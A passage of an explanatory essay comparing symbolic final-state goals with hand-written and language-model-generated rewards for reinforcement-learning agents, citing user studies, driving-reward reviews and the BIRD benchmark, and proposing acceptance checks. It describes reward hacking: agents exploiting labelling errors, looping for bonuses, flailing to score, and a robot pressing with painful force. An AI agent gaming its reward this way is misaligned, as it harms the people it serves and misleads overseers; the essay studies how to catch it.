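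A follow-up study, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether working through examples would help. It asked people a similar question with only two answers, valid or invalid. Before answering, some participants had to draw routes that met the specification, either three that won or one that lost. They spent about twice as long on the task as the control group but were not significantly more accurate (66% to 67%, against 62%). Where the software gave no feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the specification. Overall accuracy was 65%, which isn't clearly better than the 45% in the first study, because guessing between two answers scores 50%.

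Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find the awkward cases and show them to people. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) tested a tool of this kind in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. The tool takes several candidate specifications and finds cases on which they disagree. The user accepts or rejects each case, and the tool discards candidates that conflict with the answers. For three access-control policies, which set who may do what with a document or server, 40% to 46% of people chose correctly by reading the candidates, compared with 60% to 70% using the tool. The improvement was not significant for one policy.

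Novices who used the tool on linear temporal logic chose the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% to 44% for trained people in earlier studies. The comparison favours the novices, because they only judged examples and the right formula was always among the candidates, while the trained people had to write a formula themselves. Still, the policy results are good evidence that people are better at judging concrete cases than formulas.

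None of these studies tested final-state goals, which are much simpler. The specifications in the 2023 study had 17 to 49 symbols, nested up to four levels deep. The goal ⟨{delivered-coffee}, {vase-broken}⟩ has two fluents and no time intervals, so most people could probably read it correctly. End states may also be easier to think about than routes. In a study from *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), some participants ignored constraints on an agent's route when the question also gave its start and end states.

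But besides reading a goal correctly, the user has to judge whether every behaviour that satisfies it is acceptable, which is the kind of question participants found so hard. A short goal makes this harder in one respect, because it permits more behaviours. The goal ⟨{delivered-coffee}, ∅⟩ is clear, but it gives a person inclined to approve it no reason to think of vases. So the studies don't show that people misread fluents and goals, but they are a good reason not to accept a goal just because its author has read it and agreed.

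### An acceptance procedure

The engineer can combine five checks, two before training and three after it. The table shows what each would find in the vase example:

| Check | No fluent for the vase | Fluent that the goal ignores | Fluent in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Nothing | The breakage, if a symbolic action lists it | A plan that can't succeed without breaking the vase |
| Counterexample states | Nothing | The missing condition | Confirmation that the goal excludes a broken vase |
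| Held-out starts | Nothing | Nothing, if the test counts only successes | Starts from which the agent breaks the vase and fails |
| Label logs | Nothing | The breakage | Breakages, if the labels are correct |
| Rollout inspection | The breakage | The breakage | Breakages that the labels missed |

**Plan review.** A planner should produce several different plans for the goal and list, for each plan, the fluents it changes that the goal doesn't mention. The user then decides whether each change is acceptable. Seeing different plans gives the user more chances to notice unwanted effects, including ones missing from the model. For instance, someone who knows the building may object to a plan that goes through the gallery. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a check that finds no problems gives false assurance if the planning model is incorrect.

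**Counterexample states.** A program can generate final states that satisfy the goal and ask the user which ones are acceptable. With vase-broken added, OfficeWorld has fifteen fluents. The goal ⟨{delivered-coffee}, ∅⟩ leaves fourteen of them open, which allows 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. A more practical method starts from the planner's predicted outcome and changes one open fluent at a time, which gives at most fourteen states to review. A user who rejects the state with the broken vase has found a condition missing from the goal. This method misses harms that depend on a combination of fluents, so the engineer should also include states that change any pairs that look risky.

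Showing two states side by side makes the difference between them easier to see. The engineer can also include a few plainly unacceptable states to catch automatic approval. If the user approves those, the engineer can't rely much on the other approvals.

**Held-out starts.** After training, the engineer should test the agent on starting positions and layouts it didn't train on. If 300 independent runs all succeed, the failure rate on starts of that kind is probably below 1%, by the same rule of thumb as for labelling errors. Random starts may miss the dangerous cases, so the engineer should deliberately add some, such as starts where the vase is on the shortest route, the vase has moved, or the coffee has already arrived. For the party robot, a test with the guests in different seats would show whether it had learned the rule or only the seating plan.

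The same runs produce a log of the labels at every step. For each fluent that the goal doesn't mention, a program should count the runs in which that fluent's value changed, even if it later changed back. The user can then read a short report such as "the vase broke in 40 of 300 runs". This finds damage that the plan review missed because no symbolic action listed it. The engineer also has to compare a sample of the labels with what actually happened, since an agent may have learned to exploit a labelling error.

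**Rollout inspection.** Only a person watching the agent, or a sensor outside the labelling function, can find harm that no fluent represents. Rare harms, like false successes, take many recordings to find. If the robot breaks the vase in 1% of runs, a person has to watch 299 random recordings for a 95% chance of seeing it. The engineer should add the fastest runs to the random sample, because an agent is most likely to have ignored something when it takes a shortcut.

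In the user study for *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), people read a description of the desired behaviour, answered questions to check that they had understood it, and then watched videos of trained agents. This works well for testing whether an agent follows known rules, but viewers who look only for violations of a written list may overlook whatever the list left out. To catch such omissions, it is better to ask viewers what changed in the room and whether anything looked wrong before showing them the goal.

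For any harm found during the inspection, the engineer should add a new fluent to the labelling function and the domain model. After retraining the agent, the engineer should repeat the last three checks with new starts and new recordings. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise also suggest tracking side effects while a plan is running. The program that audits the label logs could do this after the agent enters service, and alert someone when an unmentioned fluent changes.

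## Symbolic goals compared with hand-written rewards

A hand-written reward needs the same checks, because an agent trained on one can also break a vase that nobody mentioned. The case for symbolic goals therefore depends partly on how well people, and now language models, can write rewards directly.

### What a hand-written reward does well

A reward function returns a number, so it can express degrees and trade-offs. For example, a car should arrive soon, use little fuel and not jolt its passengers. An engineer can weight these quantities and let the agent find the best compromise. To write a final-state goal, the engineer would have to choose a cut-off for each quantity and turn it into a true-or-false fluent such as jolted-passengers. Every jolt above the cut-off would then count the same.

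An engineer who writes a reward by hand doesn't need a vocabulary, a domain model or a separate labelling function. The reward code can read a speed or a joint angle directly. For "run as fast as possible", the whole reward can be the robot's forward speed, whereas a final-state goal can only set a speed or distance to reach. This reward also gives the agent feedback at every step.

Language models now do much of the work of writing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes Eureka, one of the first systems to use them this way. A language model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions. The system trains an agent with each one and keeps the reward whose agent scores best. It then shows the model how each part of that reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch.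 In one run, where a robot arm had to press a button, the best of the first eight rewards led to success in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. With Text2Reward, a person can instead watch videos of the agent and type corrections.

### Experts' rewards for a small grid

People find rewards surprisingly hard to write. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent on a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 cells. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. It should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible.

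The participants had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise specifies the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added other rewards. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards still had the correct optimal policy. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so 53% of the participants had misspecified the task.

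One participant, on the smaller grid, chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The rewards rank the situations reasonably, but the agent maximizes their sum over time. Suppose food and water are 9 steps apart. On a successful trip from the water to the food and back, the agent earns about 9 × 0.3 on the way there, 10 × 1 while eating, and 9 × −1 on the way back, when it is both hungry and thirsty. That is 3.7 over 28 steps. Staying by the water earns it up to 8.4 in the same time, so the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat.

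Most participants (83%) chose numbers by ranking situations in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did during training. The ranking with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 had almost no correlation with the ranking at γ = 0.8 (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). A reward tuned by trial and error may therefore stop working when someone changes the learning settings. In a survey for the same paper, 92% of the 24 practitioners reported using trial and error to design rewards.

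The correct reward in this study depends on a single fluent, hungry, and the participants' mistakes came from the numbers they added. Computing the reward from the fluent would have prevented those mistakes. But a final-state goal can't express the task, which is about how long the agent stays fed. Expressing it would take a one-state reward machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever hungry is false. An engineer who chooses the step rewards for a taskable environment can also repeat the participants' mistake, as happened with the robot that received 0.1 per step for wandering. The study used only one toy task, so the 53% doesn't indicate how often experts fail elsewhere.

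### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Published rewards have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training agents to drive. At least 13 used rewards that encouraged driving habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as results. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

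The researchers compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, using the nine rewards for which they could calculate returns. Seven gave the car that crashes a higher return.

For the other two, they asked how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. The break-even probability of success, p, satisfies

return for parking = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for a crash

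*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving reward that gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when 5/6 of trips succeed, so a car that crashes on one trip in seven earns more on average than a parked car. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the break-even rate is one crash per 55 km.

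Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would score higher by driving than by not driving. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

A symbolic goal doesn't solve this problem. With the goal ⟨{at-destination}, {crashed}⟩ and the undiscounted bonus, the return is the probability of success. A crash counts as a failure, but no worse a failure than staying parked, so both have a return of 0. A car that arrives safely on 1 trip in 100 and crashes on the other 99 has a return of 0.01, so the agent drives. To make parking better unless the car arrives safely on at least 9,999 trips in 10,000, the engineer has to add a crash penalty 9,999 times as large as the bonus.

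### Comparing weights with people's judgements

One way to catch such faults is to check whether a reward ranks recorded runs as a person would. In their 2025 paper, Muslimani and colleagues do this with a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs ranked as the person does − pairs ranked the other way) / all pairs

A reward that agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. The researchers tested the score with 11 practitioners, who chose between finished reward functions for the food-and-water grid. The practitioners chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often when they had the score.

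In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task, setting eight weights for landing a spacecraft in a simulator. Both groups saw how each pair of recorded landings scored under their weights, but only the second group also saw the alignment score. Agents trained with the second group's rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the first group.

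These groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. But both groups adjusted their weights many times, an average of 44 with the score and 50 without it, for a single task whose eight reward terms someone had already written.

An engineer could use the same score to check a reward computed from a symbolic goal. A low score might mean that the goal leaves out something people care about along the route.

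### BIRD: rewards written by language models

If a language model does the tuning, those 50 adjustments cost computing time instead of a person's time. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, is the broadest test of how well this works. Its benchmark, BIRD, breaks 14 published methods into interchangeable parts and runs them under the same conditions. The researchers compared six of them:

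| Method | How it searches | How it judges a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Keeps the best reward in each batch and revises it | Score supplied with the environment |
| REvolve | Breeds several separate groups of rewards | Score supplied with the environment |
| RF-Agent | Explores a tree of earlier rewards | Score supplied with the environment |
| R* | Combines parts of earlier rewards and readjusts their numbers | Score supplied with the environment |
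| CARD | Revises a single reward each round | Doesn't rank rewards, but can reject one before training |
| RDA | Splits the task into subtasks and revises the best reward | Ratings of video frames by a vision-language model |

The tests covered 21 simulated tasks, including pushing objects, running, feeding a patient and walking on two legs. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search had five rounds of eight rewards, so it trained 40 agents, except for searches with CARD, which trained far fewer.

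REvolve did best overall, behind only RDA on the walking and crawling tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest. The researchers then took three of the methods and switched on 30 design choices, such as showing the model the environment's code or keeping a larger population of rewards. Only four clearly helped:

- testing each agent at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward
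- summarizing the feedback for the language model
- judging rewards by how often the agent completed the task
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

The researchers also tried 24 combinations of simple choices, starting from RDA. The best combination and a variant that used the environment's score instead of video ratings took the top two places overall, and kept them when the researchers excluded the tasks used during development. Simple searches therefore work well, and much of the added complexity in published methods may be unnecessary.

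Better scores did not always mean better behaviour. Two authors watched 257 video clips of trained agents and rated whether each agent completed its task and whether it did so naturally. The clips included 67 policies for walking or crawling with a simulated humanoid robot. Nine of these earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the hand-written reward supplied with the environment, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing their way forward. Two simple policies that the researchers then wrote by hand, one hopping along facing backwards and the other rocking in place, earned similar rewards, so the reference reward was at fault as well as the learning.

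In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's arm pressed at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The force was not visible in the video, so a person or model judging by sight could easily miss it.

The two raters were authors who knew the purpose of the study, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. Their naturalness ratings correlated moderately (0.54) on the 17 clips they both rated. The ratings for the humanoid robot are much less doubtful. The raters gave the lowest possible score in 70 of 73 ratings, always with high confidence, and few people would call hopping backwards natural walking. But the researchers had picked clips to cover a range of scores, so nine out of 67 doesn't measure how often this happens. Across all the environments, the raters judged that 75 clips completed the task well, and 11 of these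 looked unnatural.

A symbolic goal would not have prevented the hopping, because a robot that hops backwards across the room still makes at-far-wall true, and "walks naturally" is hard to write as a list of fluents. An engineer who foresaw the scratching could add either a fluent for excessive force or a numerical penalty.

In the table, four of the six methods choose rewards by a score that came with the environment, which a new task wouldn't have. RDA instead uses a vision-language model's ratings, which agree least with the benchmark score for high-scoring policies. For these policies, the ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with about 0.23 for people's ratings. A symbolic goal could define success for a new task, provided the labels are accurate. The language model would write a reward that helps the agent learn, and the system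 would keep the reward whose agent most often reached a state satisfying the goal.

### What each method can express

A symbolic goal is used to compute a reward function, which an engineer could always write by hand instead, so hand-written rewards are at least as expressive as symbolic goals. Comparisons between rewards and other formal languages are less one-sided. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. It treats an objective as a ranking of all possible policies, and counts one language as more expressive than another if it can produce every ranking the other can and at least one more.

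Linear temporal logic can't express every ranking that discounted rewards can, because a formula is either true or false for a given run. Suppose three policies always deliver the coffee, taking 10, 14 and 24 steps. A single formula can divide them into at most two groups, so it can't rank all three. A final-state goal has the same limit unless the engineer adds step penalties or a discount factor.

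But temporal logic can also express rankings that discounted rewards can't. Suppose the robot is next to the office and enters it with probability p at each step, otherwise staying where it is. The formula "eventually at the office" is true with probability 1 for any p above zero, and with probability 0 if p is zero. With a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9, the return is

p / (1 − 0.9(1 − p))

The discounted return is 0.91 for p = 0.5, 0.09 for p = 0.01 and 0 for p = 0. Subramani and colleagues prove that returns from discounted rewards and reward machines always change gradually like this as the policy changes, so no such reward can treat every p above zero as equally good and p = 0 as worse. The undiscounted bonus can, because it gives the same return whenever the agent reaches the goal, but their definition of a reward objective excludes it by requiring γ to be below 1.

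One comparison of task-specification languages concludes that none of those studied is both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current methods. The results are limited to policies that depend only on the current state, and they don't show which language is easiest to use correctly. An engineer therefore can't choose between goals and rewards based on expressivity alone.

A program can also measure how strongly a run satisfies a formula. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) uses this measurement as the reward. For "always stay more than 1 metre from the wall", the reward would be the smallest distance from the wall during the run, minus 1. In two robot tasks, including placing a slice of bread in a toaster, agents learned better policies faster with these rewards than with hand-written ones.

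### Coffee by a quiet route

Suppose a robot is holding coffee at the machine, and the user would like it to avoid disturbing people at their desks. It has three routes:

| Route | Steps | Steps past occupied desks | Steps + 2 × desk steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 6 | 22 |
| Back corridor | 14 | 1 | 16 |
| Around the building | 24 | 0 | 24 |

A first attempt at a hand-written reward might give the robot 5 points for reaching the coffee machine and 20 for a delivery, and subtract 1 for every step and another 2 for each step near a desk. If the machine isn't near a desk, the robot can step away and back for a penalty of 2 and collect another 5. With no discounting and a limit of 1,000 steps, repeating this earns about 1,500 points, so the robot never delivers. A better version drops the two bonuses, keeps the penalties and ends the episode when the coffee arrives. The robot then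 takes the back corridor, which has the lowest total penalty. For this one task, that reward is only a few lines of code and is hard to improve on.

With the symbolic goal ⟨{delivered-coffee}, ∅⟩ and ordinary step penalties, the robot takes the direct route. If the engineer adds a memory fluent, passed-desk, and the user forbids passed-desk, the robot goes around the building. If that route is closed, the task becomes impossible, even though the user would have accepted the back corridor. If the user instead forbade a fluent for "passed more than two desk steps", the robot would take the back corridor, but three desk steps would then be as bad as six. The low-level state would also need to count desk steps up to three, which multiplies the number of states by up to four.

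**Goal with numerical costs.** The user keeps the goal ⟨{delivered-coffee}, ∅⟩, and the engineer adds the desk penalty to the environment's own reward. This already fits Illanes and colleagues' definition of a taskable environment. With γ = 1 and R = 0, the best policy still reaches the goal but now takes the back corridor. If the user asks for mail next, the robot will avoid the desks on that task too, without anyone writing another reward.

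For a single delivery, the hybrid and the good hand-written reward are the same function. The hybrid is better from the second task onwards, because the desk penalty applies to every goal. It is also better than the goal alone whenever the user has a preference the robot should sometimes violate.

The engineer can set the penalty, w, by asking the user to compare routes. If the user prefers the back corridor to the direct route, then 14 + w must be less than 10 + 6w, so w is above 0.8. If the user also prefers the back corridor to going around the building, w is below 10. Any value between 0.8 and 10 gives the right choice here, though other journeys may narrow the range.

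If the agent uses options, the engineer also has to include the desk penalty in each option's own reward. Otherwise the option for walking to the office will learn the direct route, and the meta-controller can't change it.

Some users would find it easier to set a limit than a price. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes constrained optimization as a more direct way to specify behaviour. The designer states a limit, and the learning algorithm finds the weight needed to meet it. The usual kind of limit applies to the average, which can have odd effects. If the user allows two desk steps per delivery on average, the fastest permitted policy takes the direct route one time in five and the back corridor otherwise:

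0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

The average trip is then 13.2 steps instead of 14, but every fifth delivery passes all the desks. If that is unacceptable, the user needs a limit for each delivery, which the memory fluent provides.

### Whether people do better with goals

Supporters of symbolic methods often assume that people find them easier. For example, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents logical specifications as a more intuitive alternative to rewards. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared goals with rewards in a user study. Participants strongly preferred goals, but even those without expertise were just as good at writing and interpreting rewards as goals.

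The result is preliminary, but it is the most direct evidence on the question, and it doesn't support the claim that users make fewer mistakes with goals. It is also consistent with the earlier finding that people approve logical specifications too readily. The clearer advantage of a goal is that a planner can work with it, so people can review a plan before training. A planner has no comparable use for four reward values for hunger and thirst.

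Rewards found by search may be even harder to interpret. In the BIRD experiments, more revision generally didn't bring the generated rewards closer to the reference reward. Over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Closeness to the reference reward also didn't predict which agents would do well. A generated reward can therefore train an agent well without describing the task well, so the user still needs a separate statement of what counts as success.

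### Effort, errors and later changes

| | Hand-written reward | Symbolic goal | Goal with numerical costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | Write and tune one reward | Write fluents and labels, and usually symbolic actions | The same, plus a few costs |
| Tenth task | Write and tune a tenth reward | Write two lists of fluents | Write two lists of fluents |
| Can express | Anything the code can measure, in degrees | Conditions on the final state, including recorded events | Both |
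| Learning speed | Fast if the intermediate rewards are good | Slow from the goal alone, faster with a good plan and existing skills | Like a goal, with extra feedback from the costs |
| Transparency | Short code, but with effects that depend on how rewards add up | A readable list that a planner can use | A readable list and a few prices |
| Typical errors | Loops, wrong weights, omitted harms | Missing fluents, wrong labels, poor choice of γ or R | The same as for goals, plus wrong prices |
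| Later changes | Edit the weights and retrain | Edit the goal, then retrain or recombine skills | Either |

None of these studies timed people writing a domain model, so they don't show when writing one saves time overall. The computation needed to repeat reward design is easier to estimate. At BIRD's usual budget of 40 agents per search, ten tasks would require 400 training runs. For the walking and crawling tasks, a search took about 24 hours on average on a high-end graphics processor. With a symbolic goal, each new task needs one training run, or less if the agent already has the skills. But the engineer has to build the labelling function first, and may then need many runs to set the shared costs and γ.

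The two approaches also differ after the robot enters service. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes reward design as a cycle in which the designer finds a situation where the reward encourages the wrong behaviour, revises the reward, then finds another. The paper's method looks for such situations before deployment. It treats the designer's current reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and proposes new environments where further evidence would be most useful. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in unfamiliar environments faster than ordinary revision did. A similar method could choose the held-out layouts for testing a symbolic goal.

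Changing a goal affects only the tasks that use it. If one user forbids the robot to enter B during coffee deliveries, mail deliveries stay the same. But changing a shared penalty affects every task. If the engineer responds to a noise complaint by raising the desk penalty from 2 to 12, the total penalty for the back corridor rises to 26, while the total for the trip around the building stays at 24. Every coffee delivery on this route then goes around the building, which takes 24 steps. The engineer also has to retrain every walking skill with the new penalty and retest a sample of old goals. If only one user wants more quiet, it is safer to set the penalty separately for each task and train the skills in advance for two or three values.
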